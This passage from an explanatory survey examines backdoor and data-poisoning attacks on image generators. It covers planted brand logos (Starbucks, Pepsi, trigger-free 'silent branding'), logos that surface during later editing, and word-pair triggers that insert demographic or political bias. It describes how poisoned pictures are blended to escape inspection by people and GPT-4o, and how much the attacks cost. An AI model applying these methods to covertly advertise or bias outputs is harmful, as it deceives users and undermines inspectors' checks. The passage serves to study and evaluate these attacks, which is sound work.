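Here $X_i$ is the set of objects in prompt $i$, $Y_i$ is the set in the caption of its image, and $N$ is the number of images. The fraction is the number of objects in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. A score of 0 means a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. On prompts with the product words, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.73 in its clean version, 0.85 with the triggered backdoor and 0.91 in the extreme case. The clean score is already high because a caption rarely uses the same words as the prompt, so the differences between the scores matter more than the scores themselves.

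A simpler measure, the miss rate, is the share of images that a classifier labels as not matching their prompt. When the backdoor was triggered, it rose from 1.1% to 8.1% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 0.1% to 23% for Kandinsky. DeepFloyd-IF's miss rate only reached 0.5%, but its other bias scores barely changed either, so the backdoor may have been weak.

The captions show what the logos displaced. With "coffee" as the trigger in Stable Diffusion 1.5, "Starbucks" appeared 632 more times than before, while "living" appeared 116 fewer times and "couch" 63 fewer. Prompts describing someone drinking coffee at home apparently produced fewer living rooms. With "drink" as the trigger, "Coca-Cola" gained 475 mentions and "pizza" lost 79.

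The branding also appeared in unrelated pictures. The team tested the same generator on 369 general prompts about people, objects and jobs, only 2.4% of which contained a trigger. Mentions of "cup" rose from 31 to 223 and of "green" from 29 to 212, which is consistent with a Starbucks cup. The study's 72,709 images average about 3,000 per generator and set of prompts, so only about 70 of these images would have had a trigger in the prompt. Most of the additional cups and green must therefore have come from prompts with no trigger.

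Even so, a general check for bias could miss the backdoor. The team also measured how evenly the objects in the captions were distributed, with higher scores for more varied sets. On the general prompts, the score for Stable Diffusion 1.5 rose slightly after the attack, from 7.1 to 7.8, so an inspector relying on that score alone would have rated the backdoored generator as less biased than the clean one. On prompts with the product words, the score fell from 12.1 to 4.3.

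### Turning "cola" into Pepsi

An attacker may not need to control the training. In *What's Pulling the Strings?*, Chang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether data poisoning could get a brand into a generator. They took pictures with clear Pepsi branding and changed "pepsi cola" to "cola" in the captions. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on a mixture of these and ordinary captioned pictures, with the Pepsi pictures making up less than 1% of the total.

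After one or two epochs (full passes through the training data), the generator still drew plain cola. From the third epoch on, most of its images had something resembling the Pepsi logo. People could directly recognise the logo as Pepsi's in 3.4% of images at epoch 4, 29.0% at epoch 6 and 54.8% at epoch 10, when the experiment ended.

As with the two judges in the earlier attack, the result at epoch 4 depends on whether the standard is "resembling" or "recognisable". Chang and colleagues used the stricter standard, so their 54.8% may be a stronger result than it looks beside the 88% for Stable Diffusion's text encoder. They also found no clear logo in 160 pictures of a girl drinking cola generated by the unaltered Stable Diffusion 2.1. If the prompts were similar, the attack caused nearly all of the 54.8%. The rate was still rising at the end, but it depended on the victim training for long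 enough, which a poisoner can't control.

These pictures are hard to filter out because their captions are true, since a can of Pepsi is a can of cola. Chang and colleagues' detector looks for pictures that don't match their captions. It caught all the poisoned samples from two attacks that confuse dogs and cats, with a false alarm rate of 0.4%, but it could not separate the Pepsi pictures from the rest.

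### Unaltered generators advertise too

Image generators without a backdoor often draw logos that nobody requested. Chang and colleagues measured this with 30 everyday objects and prompts such as "a girl holding a laptop". They generated 160 images per object with each open model and 20 with each closed one, then repeated the test with "with brand" and "without brand" added to the prompt. They inspected all 79,200 images themselves. The table shows how often a clearly recognisable logo appeared with the original prompts.

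| Model | Cola | Laptop | Luxury bag with monogram | Luxury electric car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 9% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 41% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 74% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Flux-1 | 59% | 24% | 96% | 0% |
| DALL-E 3 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Midjourney | 35% | 85% | 0% | 10% |
| Tongyi Wanxiang | 70% | 20% | 50% | 10% |

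The figures for the last three models are rough. Midjourney's 35% for cola is 7 images out of 20, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 59%. But the rates vary far too much for sampling error to explain. As with pictures of doctors, the clean rate depends on the model and the prompt. Stable Diffusion 1.4's rate for electric cars was zero, which suggests that little of the 94% for Jiang and colleagues' Tesla backdoor came from logos the model would have drawn anyway.

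Among open models, newer ones tend to draw more logos. Chang and colleagues connect this with realism, since a generator that draws cans convincingly will also draw what is printed on them. *From Unlearning to UNBRANDING* (2025) found the same trend with prompts written to evoke brands. Its average brand-presence score rose from 0.49 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 0.62 for XL and 0.75 for 3.5.

Shen, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *CIDER*, tested Imagen 4, Seedream 3.0, Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX.1 with 220 prompts that name no brand but tend to produce one, such as a red supercar outside a fast-food restaurant. They scored each image for neutrality:

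$$\text{BNS}=\exp\left(-0.75\,(s_1+0.9\,s_2+0.81\,s_3+\dots)\right)$$

Here $s_1$ is the judge model's confidence in the most obvious brand element, $s_2$ in the next, and so on. An image without brands scores 100%, an image with one brand detected at full confidence scores 47%, and an image with two scores 24%. All four generators averaged between 29% and 33%, so a typical image had the equivalent of one or two brands detected at full confidence. These prompts were meant to provoke branding, so the averages would be higher for a random sample of users' prompts.

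Asking for no logo helps less than one would expect. In tests by Shen and colleagues, it raised the scores to between 34% and 39%. Chang and colleagues found that adding "without brand" removed all cola logos from Stable Diffusion 3.5's images but raised the share of its laptops with a logo from 12% to 59%. A user who still gets a logo after asking for none therefore cannot tell from this whether somebody planted it.

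### Why this helps a covert advertiser

Because image generators also add logos by accident, a heavy skew toward one brand doesn't prove that Y-Tech made a deal with it. If a journalist noticed that Y-Tech's generator kept drawing McDonald's burgers, the company could answer that the web is full of McDonald's pictures and that its competitors' models do much the same with cola. That answer would be plausible and might even be true. Chang and colleagues found that, for nearly every object with accidental logos, a single brand accounted for more than 73% of those logos, often well above its market share.

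The researchers looked for a commercial motive in one case. The parent company of Tongyi Wanxiang was an early investor in the Chinese carmaker XPeng, yet the model tended to draw Teslas. They concluded that the branding seemed unrelated to ownership. That conclusion is reasonable for this model, but the test is weak because outsiders can only compare the logos with what they know about a company's interests.

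The excuse that branding is accidental works best for the brands that gain least from a backdoor. Three quarters of Stable Diffusion 3.5's cola pictures already have a clear logo. If most of these are Coca-Cola's, a backdoor for Coca-Cola could add little more than 25 percentage points, and hardly anyone would notice the change. Pepsi could gain much more, but it would look odd if the generator suddenly showed the smaller brand more often than Coca-Cola. The three brands in the 2023 attack are all market leaders, so they were relatively easy to hide. A completely new brand's logo couldn't be explained as accidental, although Chang and colleagues note that a logo detector trained on known brands might not recognise it.

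Comparing the generator with a clean copy would settle the matter, but no clean copy exists if Y-Tech trained its own generator on branded pictures from the beginning. Proof would then have to come from its contracts, its training data or an employee. DALL-E 3 drew no laptop logos at all, and Chang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI blocks them. The excuse is weaker if a provider can remove logos but leaves one company's in place.

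### Brands in newer tools

Later attacks have moved away from using a product word in the original prompt as the trigger. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) makes logos appear without any trigger. In *Generate "Normal", Edit Poisoned*, Sun, Hon and colleagues (2026) make the logo become noticeable only when the user edits the picture with a different AI model. The first image contains a logo too faint for people to notice. If the user then asks an editor such as Gemini to add a related product, the editor may reproduce the faint logo in full.

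The product word still works as a kind of trigger, but it now appears in the request to the second model, which edits the picture. When the picture contained a hidden Mercedes-Benz logo, asking the editor to add a car produced a visible Mercedes logo 45% of the time, compared with 4% for a bag. The 4% doesn't show how often the logo would appear on cars without the hidden one, since an editor may put a Mercedes badge on some cars anyway.

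Across six logos, the attack succeeded in 44.4% of edits when the attacker ran the service that made the first image, and in 32.2% when the attacker only distributed an altered generator and couldn't control how people used it. Both rates are well below the 88% for "burger", "coffee" and "drink" in Stable Diffusion, but the user is much less likely to trace the logo to its source. The first image looks normal and nobody has tampered with the editor, which is a trusted product, so a user would naturally suspect that the editor is biased toward famous brands. Sun and colleagues could prevent most of these logos by redrawing the image's background before editing, but a user would first need a reason to suspect the image.

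## A logo that appears without any trigger word

The brand attacks described so far need a trigger word such as "burger", either in the prompt or in a later request to edit the picture. Sangwon Jang and colleagues removed this requirement in *Silent Branding Attack*. A user who asks their poisoned generator for a giraffe, a bathroom or a plate of food may get an image with an unfamiliar company's logo somewhere in the scene.

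The attacker alters only a set of training pictures. In the paper's scenario, the owner of a company called Avengers wants people to see its new logo. An attacker takes a good collection of captioned pictures, adds the logo to some of them without changing the captions, and uploads the collection to a dataset-sharing site. Someone downloads it and fine-tunes an image generator on it. When that person later asks for a backpack on a sunny hill, the generator produces one with the Avengers logo on it.

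This is data poisoning in the strict sense, like the Pepsi experiment by Chang and colleagues. That experiment, however, altered only data about cola and targeted only cola prompts.

### A pattern that no caption explains

Jang and colleagues first tried the idea with a toy. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL on pictures of the same toy in many places and styles, with captions that described everything except the toy. They then gave the model plain prompts such as "a cozy campfire scene", and the toy appeared in all the example images.

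The denoising loss explains why. When captions include "backpack" for every picture with a backpack, the network can link backpacks to that word, and prompts without the word seldom produce one. The toy has no such word. It appears alongside captions about campfires, streets and kitchens, so the network lowers its loss by predicting the toy whatever the caption is. If a share $r$ of the training pictures contains the pattern, and the captions give no clue about which ones, a network that learned the dataset perfectly would satisfy

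$$P(\text{pattern}\mid c)=r\quad\text{for every prompt } c$$

Here $P$ is the probability that a generated image contains the pattern. If a quarter of the training pictures contain a logo, a quarter of the generated images should contain it, whatever their subject.

A harmless version of this happens when people fine-tune a generator on their own photographs. If every photograph of a dog shows the same sofa and the captions don't mention it, the sofa tends to appear in generated images of the dog.

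*DIAGNOSIS* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had already used the same effect to help artists prove that somebody had trained a model on their pictures without permission. The method warps the pictures so slightly that people hardly notice, then checks whether a suspect model's images have the same distortion. In one version the distortion appeared only after a trigger word, and in the other it appeared for any prompt. The method identified models trained without permission with 100% accuracy under various settings. That figure measures verdicts on whole models, and a model can be detected even when far fewer than 100% of its images show the distortion. The result is still independent evidence that a generator can learn an uncaptioned pattern too subtle for most viewers to see.

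### Hiding the logo in the training pictures

A logo pasted at random onto a picture is easy to spot, and the researchers found that models trained on such pictures reproduce it prominently, like a watermark. So they built an automatic system that makes the logo look like part of the scene. It first trains an image generator to draw the logo. The generator then finds a plausible place for the logo in each picture, such as a bag or the back of a chair, and redraws only that place in the picture's own style. A last step sharpens the details. The system works poorly on smooth, plain pictures such as snowfields, where a logo stands out, and the researchers left out pictures where it repeatedly failed.

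In a test of whether people would notice, each participant viewed 25 altered pictures, all with the same logo, mixed with 25 untouched ones, and decided one at a time whether each was suitable for training. Participants knew that an attacker might have manipulated some of the pictures. Even so, they flagged only 0.5% to 1.5% as manipulated, with little difference between altered and untouched ones. By contrast, they easily caught the randomly pasted logos.

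This result is striking because each participant saw the same logo 25 times, but two details make it somewhat less impressive. The count includes only pictures that participants rejected specifically for manipulation, not those they rejected for looking odd or badly drawn. The main test logos were also invented with an image generator so that nobody would know them, and a familiar logo such as the Nike swoosh would probably attract more attention.

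GPT-4o answered the same questions and rejected 6.2% of the altered pictures, according to the paper's chart. This was slightly more than people rejected and close to GPT-4o's false-alarm rate on untouched pictures. It did better when shown several pictures together, because the repetition of the logo was then visible.

The trained model's owner would not notice the tampering from its general performance either. The CLIP score was 0.314 after training on the original pictures and 0.313 after training on the altered ones. A measure of how well the model had learned an artistic style fell from 0.880 to 0.872.

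### How a detector decides that the logo is there

The main measure of the attack's success is the logo inclusion rate, which is the share of generated images in which an automatic detector finds the target logo. The researchers calculated it on 100 images generated from prompts that were not in the training data and did not include the word "logo", then averaged the result over eight invented logos.

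The detector works in two stages. An object-finding model marks every region of the image that looks like a logo of any kind. A second model turns each region into a vector and compares it with the vectors of reference pictures of the target logo, including versions in other styles. The score for a region is the average similarity

$$s=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(u,v_i)$$

where $u$ is the region's vector, $v_1,\dots,v_N$ are the reference vectors, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The image counts as a success if any region scores above 0.5.

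Human viewers and GPT-4o each agreed with the detector on 85% of the images it marked as successes. If that share holds throughout, a reported success rate of 45% corresponds to about 38% by human judgement. The true rate could be higher, because the researchers didn't have anyone check for logos the detector missed, and they acknowledge that it can miss heavily stylised ones.

The paper gives no rate for a model trained on the untouched pictures. That rate should be close to zero, since the researchers had just invented the logos, which therefore could not have been in Stable Diffusion XL's original training data. The detector could still produce a few false alarms by matching similar shapes. The researchers mention that a yellow smiling-face logo often matched yellow circles until they added more reference pictures.

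A second measure, the first-attack epoch, is how many epochs the model has to train before the logo appears. The researchers generated four images after each epoch and noted the first epoch in which at least one image contained the logo.

### Results on two datasets and three generators

One dataset had 3,000 Midjourney images from a public collection and represented users who want better general quality. The other had the 78 cards of an old tarot deck, which people use to teach a generator its drawing style. The researchers compared Stable Diffusion XL with the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the newer FLUX. The Stable Diffusion XL figures in that comparison match its results when every picture was altered, so the other two generators were presumably also trained on fully altered datasets.

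| Generator | Share of pictures altered | Midjourney: inclusion rate | Midjourney: first-attack epoch | Tarot: inclusion rate | Tarot: first-attack epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 25% | 10.5% | 28.0 | 14.3% | 82.3 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 50% | 25.6% | 19.5 | 21.3% | 42.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 100% | 45.0% | 10.4 | 39.7% | 28.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 100% | 27.6% | 12.1 | 44.9% | 37.1 |
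| FLUX | 100% | 23.9% | 11.0 | 33.9% | 76.8 |

The attack worked on all three generators without being adapted to any of them, because the logo is part of the pictures. Jang and colleagues warn against ranking the generators by these figures because the generators differ in design and image size.

Every rate is well below the share of altered pictures. On the Midjourney images, Stable Diffusion XL drew the logo about half as often as it appeared in the training pictures. The toy appeared in every example image, while the logo appeared in fewer than half even when all the training pictures had it. A small logo blended into a chair contributes much less to the loss than a whole toy does, so the network probably learns it less thoroughly. Blending in the logo to hide it from inspectors may therefore also weaken the attack.

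The first-attack epoch is a less reliable measure. On the Midjourney images with 25% altered, the logo first appeared at epoch 28 on average, yet the researchers measured the 10.5% inclusion rate at epoch 20. The mismatch is larger for FLUX on the tarot cards, where they measured a 33.9% rate at epoch 50. At that rate, four images should include at least one logo about 81% of the time, so an average first appearance around epoch 77 is surprisingly late. A few logos that appeared late may have raised the average. The measure also uses a single prompt for each dataset, and the tarot prompt may have been difficult.

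The paper doesn't break the rates down by subject either, though an advertiser would care a great deal about which objects the logo appeared on. Its test prompts include a clock tower and a GPS device, which offer natural places for a logo, and a giraffe and a plate of food, which mostly don't.

### Why a trigger needs so much less poisoned data

The researchers also tested two versions with a trigger. In the first, they added the phrase "4K, high quality" to the captions of the altered pictures only. Users often add such phrases to prompts, hoping for a better image. In the second, they left the captions alone and put the logo only on pictures of backpacks.

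| Share of Midjourney pictures altered | No trigger | "4K, high quality" | "backpack" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Not tested | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| 5% | Not tested | 45.5% | 48.5% |
| 10% | Not tested | 51.5% | 61.0% |
| 25% | 10.5% | 65.0% | 78.5% |
| 50% | 25.6% | Not tested | Not tested |
| 100% | 45.0% | Not tested | Not tested |

With a trigger, altering 5% of the pictures was about as effective as altering all of them without one. The figures for the triggered attack are less certain because they are all multiples of a half, which suggests that they are averages over two logos rather than eight.

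Jang and colleagues explain the difference with "concept sparsity", a term from the Nightshade attack. Even a large dataset contains few pictures of any one thing. What matters is the share of altered pictures among those that match the user's prompt:

$$r=\frac{m}{m+k}$$

Here $m$ is the number of altered pictures that match the prompt, and $k$ is the number of unaltered pictures that match it. Suppose an attacker alters 150 pictures in a dataset of 3,000. Without a trigger, the other 2,850 all count towards $k$, because each of them trains the network to produce pictures without a logo, so $r$ is 5%. If the trigger phrase "4K, high quality" appears only in the captions of the altered pictures, $k$ is zero and $r$ is 100%.

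The Pepsi experiment fits this account. Chang and colleagues needed only 125 Pepsi pictures, and an ordinary dataset has few other pictures of cola to dilute them. The researchers also had the advantage of a famous logo, which the generator may already have partly learned.

But dilution can't be the full explanation. When every picture contains the logo, $r$ is 100% without a trigger too, yet the inclusion rate was only 45%, while the phrase produced 65% with a quarter as many altered pictures. The way generators exaggerate the prompt's effect may account for the rest. A logo tied to a phrase mainly affects the guess made with the prompt, so the program amplifies it. If the network has learned the logo for every prompt, the logo also affects the guess made without one, and largely cancels out of the difference that the program amplifies. Jang and colleagues did not test this explanation,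 but it follows from how the program combines the two guesses.

An older experiment supports the same conclusion. Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, added a fixed patch to pictures of various objects, labelled them all as garbage trucks, and trained Stable Diffusion on the result. The mislabelled pictures made up 10% of a dataset with ten kinds of object. If the kinds were about equally common, roughly half of the pictures labelled as garbage trucks had the patch. When the researchers asked for a garbage truck, 73.4% of the images contained the patch. It was tied to one prompt and became more common than in the training data, unlike the silent logo, which was tied to no prompt and became less common.

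The number of altered pictures matters as well as their share. At 1%, only about 30 pictures had the logo. The phrase still appeared only with those pictures, but the rate was just 6.5%, apparently because 30 examples were too few for the network to learn the logo well.

Whether an attacker should use a trigger depends on how often people type it. With a quarter of the pictures altered, a logo that needs no trigger appears in 10.5% of all images. With the trigger "4K, high quality", the logo appears in 65% of images whose prompts contain the phrase. The trigger therefore brings more exposure overall if more than about 16% of prompts include it, which is conceivable for a popular phrase. For "backpack" the threshold is about 13%, and surely no general-purpose generator gets that many requests for backpacks. A backpack company might accept the smaller audience, since those users are interested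 in its product.

### From one model to the next

People post generated images online, and other people train models on them. Jang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a second model on unfiltered images from the first to see whether it would also produce the logo. They did this four times.

| Trial | Logo inclusion rate in the first model | Logo inclusion rate in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 43% |
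| 2 | 48% | 41% |
| 3 | 43% | 35% |
| 4 | 18% | 7% |

The second model also produced the logo in every trial, although the attacker had no contact with it or its training data. In the first three trials, the logo appeared at more than 80% of the original rate. This is higher than the main results would predict, since a dataset with the logo in half its pictures led to a rate of only 25.6% in those results. Jang and colleagues attribute the difference to their use of other logos. Another possibility is that a logo drawn by one generator is easier for a similar generator to learn.

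However, the rate fell in all four trials, and fastest where it was already low. If each new model keeps 84% of the previous rate, a logo that starts at 51% drops to about 30% in the fourth model. One that starts at 18% could nearly disappear after two steps.

The experiment also made it easier for the logo to spread, because the second model trained only on the first one's images. If 10% of a new dataset came from a poisoned model that puts the logo in 51% of its images, about 5% of the dataset would contain the logo, far below the lowest share that the researchers tested without a trigger. The logo can spread to a second model, but it is unlikely to keep spreading unless somebody adds new poisoned pictures.

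### Who would train on such a dataset?

The trigger-free attack requires a quarter or more of the pictures in a dataset to have the same hidden logo, which seems unrealistic for an attacker who has to slip pictures into somebody else's collection. The complete Midjourney collection has about 1.2 million images, so a quarter would be 300,000. For a generator like Stable Diffusion, which is trained on billions of pictures, the trigger-free attack is infeasible.

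The attack is more plausible if the attacker publishes the whole dataset, because they can then alter as many pictures as their automated system can handle. Small collections for a particular style are the easiest case. Altering a quarter of a tarot deck means changing only about 20 cards, and a hobbyist who wants that style would probably download all 78 and use them as they are. But the resulting model draws tarot cards, so its audience is small.

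Users who combine several datasets unknowingly weaken the attack. If someone mixes a fully altered dataset with an equal number of clean pictures, the measured rates suggest that the logo would appear in about 26% of generated images instead of 45%. With three clean pictures for every altered one, it would appear in about 10%. A company that trains a commercial generator is likely to draw on many sources, so the models with the largest audiences are also the hardest to attack this way.

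An attacker who can persuade people to download a dataset could also offer them a finished model, which would give the attacker much more control over the result. But a dataset works with whatever generator the user prefers, including ones released later, and users have less reason to distrust a model they trained themselves.

The logo also has to escape the notice of the person who checks the training pictures but still be noticed by the people who see the generated images. In the inspection test, people who had been warned about manipulation overlooked almost all of the logos, so ordinary users, who get no warning, might overlook them too. The 85% agreement between viewers and the detector doesn't show that users would notice the logos, because those viewers had the logo in front of them and only had to decide whether it was in the image. Jang and colleagues rely on the mere-exposure effect,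 by which people come to like what they have seen before, but they did not measure it for their logos.

No independent team appears to have repeated the main experiment under the same conditions. The closest test is by Sun and colleagues, who used the method as a baseline for their own attack on FLUX. It rarely put a logo in the images, and only for Apple and McDonald's, whose logos Sun and colleagues think the model sometimes draws anyway. All of those logos were plainly visible, but the study required logos too faint for people to see. Jang and colleagues had designed their method for visible logos that fit the scene, so the result is weak evidence against the 2025 figures. It does show a limit of the principle, since a very faint pattern contributes so little to the loss that the model may not learn it through ordinary fine-tuning, even if the pattern is in every picture.

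Other recent work on covert advertising uses triggers again, and usually distributes an altered model or add-on rather than a dataset. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025) adds a Nike logo when the prompt contains "boy", and proposes to attract downloads by getting the altered model onto public rankings. *Customization under Fire* (2026) puts the backdoor in plugins, add-ons that users share and combine with a generator, and ties a brand such as Nike to a broad idea such as "sports". Common triggers like these still reach many users, and they are easier to implant than a logo that needs no trigger because the attacker doesn't have to outweigh thousands of clean pictures on every other subject.

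## Demographic and political bias set off by pairs of ordinary words

Many users will type a one-word trigger such as "boy" or "sports", but anyone who tests a model on common words can find it. *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models* (Naseh, Roh and colleagues, 2024) instead uses pairs of ordinary words, such as "doctor" and "reading". Either word alone should produce a normal image, while the two together add a feature that the attacker chose and the user never mentioned. A revised version appeared at USENIX Security in August 2025 as *Backdooring Bias (B^2) into Stable Diffusion Models*.

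The attack changes only details that the prompt leaves open. If a user asks for a doctor reading a book, the image still shows that, but the backdoor influences how the model fills in the doctor's skin color, age and clothes.

The CLIP scores fit this account. With both trigger words in the prompt, the backdoored and clean models both scored about 20, within 0.1 of each other. Naseh and colleagues take a good match between picture and prompt as a sign that users would overlook the bias. But the CLIP score is a weak measure of features that the prompt doesn't mention, and the researchers didn't ask users whether they noticed anything.

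They also argue that an attacker should keep the success rate well below 100%, because users would notice if every doctor looked the same. This is plausible, but it also makes a mediocre success rate look like an advantage.

### Why the model has to see each word alone

Suppose that an attacker fine-tunes a model only on pictures of dark-skinned doctors whose captions contain both "doctor" and "reading". The network can lower its loss by linking dark skin to the pair, but it can do so equally well by linking it to "doctor" or to "reading". A simplified formula for the pull towards the planted feature makes this clearer:

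$$s=a\,x_1+b\,x_2+c\,x_1x_2$$

Here $x_1$ is 1 if the prompt contains "doctor" and 0 if it doesn't, and $x_2$ does the same for "reading". When every caption contains both words, training can only determine the sum $a+b+c$. The attacker wants the whole effect to come from $c$, which counts only when both words are present, but other splits with the same sum fit the data equally well.

The remedy is to add ordinary pictures whose captions contain just one of the words. Pictures of doctors who aren't reading push $a$ towards zero, and pictures of other people reading push $b$ towards zero, so the pull has to come from $c$. A real network is much more complicated than this formula, but it behaved the same way. When Naseh and colleagues added more of these pictures, the bias appeared much less often for prompts with a single trigger word. Adding more poisoned pictures raised the success rate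 and, more slowly, the leakage.

### How often the bias appeared

The researchers first tested most of the backdoors by generating 1,000 images for each from one short prompt, such as "a photo of a doctor reading a book". Success rates ranged from 74.3% for a top hat on Einstein to 100% for the dark-skinned doctor and an old Chinese person eating.

These figures overstate the effect, because generating a thousand images from one sentence tests only that sentence. Real prompts also describe places, lighting and other people, and these details weaken the trigger's effect on the picture. The team therefore tested each backdoor on 300 varied prompts, with 20 images per prompt. They used LLaVA, an AI model that answers questions about pictures, to judge both these images and a clean model's images for the same prompts, so these experiments include the clean rates that the white-doctor result lacked.

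| Trigger words | Planted feature | Model | Success rate | Clean rate | Lift | Success rate ÷ clean rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "doctor", "reading" | Dark-skinned doctor | Stable Diffusion 2 | 80.8% | 18.2% | 62.6 points | 4.4 |
| "professor", "cinematic" | Female professor | Stable Diffusion XL | 68.5% | 8.6% | 59.9 points | 8.0 |
| "president", "writing" | Bald president in a red tie | Stable Diffusion XL | 64.6% | 12.0% | 52.6 points | 5.4 |
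| "Einstein", "writing" | Einstein in a top hat | Stable Diffusion 2 | 47.4% | 6.9% | 40.5 points | 6.9 |
| "president", "writing" | Yellow wall | Stable Diffusion 2 | 50.2% | 13.5% | 36.7 points | 3.7 |
| "Chinese", "eating" | Old Chinese person | Stable Diffusion XL | 68.8% | 43.9% | 24.9 points | 1.6 |

Compared with the single prompt, the success rate fell by 19 points for the doctor and by 31 for the Chinese person. The remaining effects are still too large to be due to chance. Even if all 20 images from each prompt always agreed, the margin of error across 300 prompts would be at most about six points.

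The 2024 abstract claims that the biases increase four to eight times, but the increase for "Chinese" and "eating" is only 1.6 times, and the yellow wall falls slightly short of four. The 2025 abstract omits the claim. The Chinese pair has the second-highest success rate of the six pairs but the smallest increase, because the clean model already draws an old person in 43.9% of the images.

The questions put to LLaVA were fairly loose. For the doctor, LLaVA had to answer whether the picture showed a dark-skinned person, so a dark-skinned patient could count as a success. LLaVA answered the same question about the clean model's images, which makes the increase over the clean model's rate more trustworthy than either rate alone.

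The two largest increases are for dark-skinned doctors and female professors, which clean models seldom generate. A backdoor that reinforces a stereotype, such as the one for white doctors, can raise the rate less because clean models already generate the stereotyped image often. The experiments therefore provide better evidence of how far an attacker can push a model against its existing bias than of how much an attacker could worsen that bias.

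Naseh and colleagues label two of the targets as political, but neither favours a real party or candidate. A yellow wall would carry a political message only for viewers who associate the colour with a party. *FameBias* comes closer to propaganda. Its attacks on Stable Diffusion 2 used eight popular public figures and ten trigger nouns, and prompts that would normally produce a random person produced the chosen figure instead. The paper describes the attacks as surprisingly general, but more extensive tests were still planned.

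### How much leaks from a single word

Naseh and colleagues also tested prompts with only one of the two words, and general prompts with neither. The table shows the increase over the clean model in percentage points.

| Trigger words and target | First word alone | Second word alone | Neither word | Both words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "doctor", "reading": dark skin | 17.3 | 21.3 | 0.4 | 62.6 |
| "professor", "cinematic": female | 45.0 | 22.1 | 0.6 | 59.9 |
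| "president", "writing": bald, red tie | 10.1 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 52.6 |
| "Einstein", "writing": top hat | 5.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 40.5 |
| "president", "writing": yellow wall | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 36.7 |
| "Chinese", "eating": old person | 10.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 24.9 |

A single trigger word produces almost none of the yellow wall bias, but "professor" alone produces three quarters of the increase in female professors that the full pair does, so in practice the pair is close to a one-word trigger. Naseh and colleagues list this as a limitation but don't consider it critical in most cases.

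Leakage matters more than the table suggests, because people type single words far more often than they type a particular pair. The share of all generated images that a backdoor changes is roughly

$$E=f_{12}L_{12}+f_1L_1+f_2L_2$$

where $f_{12}$ is the share of prompts with both words, $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the shares with only the first or only the second, and each $L$ is the matching lift. Suppose that for every prompt with both "doctor" and "reading", 20 prompts contain only "doctor". The 20 single-word prompts then contribute 20 × 17.3 = 346, compared with 62.6 for the pair. Leakage from "doctor" alone would account for about 85% of the additional dark-skinned doctors, before counting any from "reading".

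Naseh and colleagues chose commonly used words and wanted to take their test prompts from two large collections of real prompts. They found too few prompts containing both words of a pair, so they had GPT-4 write them all. Such pairs are also rare in web captions. LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned pictures, has 1,005 captions with "president" and "writing", 791 with "doctor" and "reading", and 7 with "professor" and "cinematic". If prompts resembled these captions, a service that handled ten million requests a day would receive about 20 containing both "doctor" and "reading", though the true rate could easily be higher.

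### Four hundred pictures among 200,000

For the main results, the researchers fine-tuned each model on the attacker's pictures. To simulate an attacker who posts pictures online for others to collect, they also mixed these pictures into larger datasets before fine-tuning.

The largest of these had 200,000 pictures, of which 400 (0.2%) were poisoned, and the planted bias still appeared at a significantly higher rate than in the clean model. But the attacker also has to supply the one-word pictures. The researchers used 400 for each of the two words, which brought the attacker's total to 1,200 pictures, or 0.6% of the dataset.

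A word pair has far less competition from ordinary pictures than the silent logo did, because only pictures whose captions contain both words compete with it directly. The LAION counts show that there are few of these. If someone added 400 poisoned pictures of reading doctors to LAION-400M, those 400 would make up about a third of all its pictures with both words in the caption.

Four hundred pictures might not be enough to poison a model trained on all of LAION-400M. That collection is 2,000 times larger than the biggest dataset in the experiment, so each poisoned picture would make up a much smaller share of the training. The team also started from already trained models, and training one from scratch could give a different result.

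The 2024 version puts the cost of the attack at $12.80 to $17.80. Of this, $10 to $15 pays for about 500 image requests to Midjourney, a commercial generator, which yield 400 usable pictures. The other $2.80 pays for GPT-4 to write the prompts. The abstract of the 2025 version gives a cost of $10 to $15.

Both estimates leave out several costs. If the attacker also had to buy the 800 one-word pictures, the total would be about $38 to $53 at the same prices. An attacker who trains the model also needs computing power, including for failed attempts. The researchers fine-tuned hundreds of models and generated more than 200,000 images, though an attacker with one target would need far fewer. The most expensive part is probably getting the pictures into somebody's dataset or persuading people to use the finished model, and neither estimate includes it.

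### A trigger can't easily be common, precise and hidden

An attacker wants a trigger that many people type, that fires only when intended, and that testers can't find. These aims conflict. Many people type "burger", but a tester who tries everyday foods will soon find it. A zero-width space is precise and invisible, but ordinary users never type it and a program can easily search for it.

*Practical, Generalizable and Robust Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) places its trigger in a natural phrase. In the example "A mouse and a cat", the trigger word is "cat", which looks normal beside "mouse". This gets past a check for odd words or characters, but the attack still reaches only people who use the phrase, so the phrase has to match something they want to draw.

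Word-pair triggers are hard to find mainly because there are so many possible pairs. A tester with a list of 1,000 nouns and 500 verbs and adjectives would have to try 1,500 single words, but 500,000 pairs of a noun with a verb or adjective. At ten images each, that is 15,000 images for the single words and five million for the pairs.

Leakage undermines this protection because a tester with a clean copy of the model can find clues without guessing the pair. Based on Naseh and colleagues' rates, a tester checking "professor" alone would need about 15 images from each model to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The estimate rises to about 50 for "reading" and dark skin, about 470 for Einstein's top hat, and about 4,300 for the yellow wall, even with the more revealing of its two words. These estimates assume that the tester already knows which feature to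 count, and a search over many words would need a stricter threshold for significance.

The word pair "female professor" therefore reaches many more users than "yellow wall", but it is also much easier to find. An attacker can hide the backdoor better by reducing the leakage, but it may then reach only a handful of people a day.

### Responding to meaning instead of words
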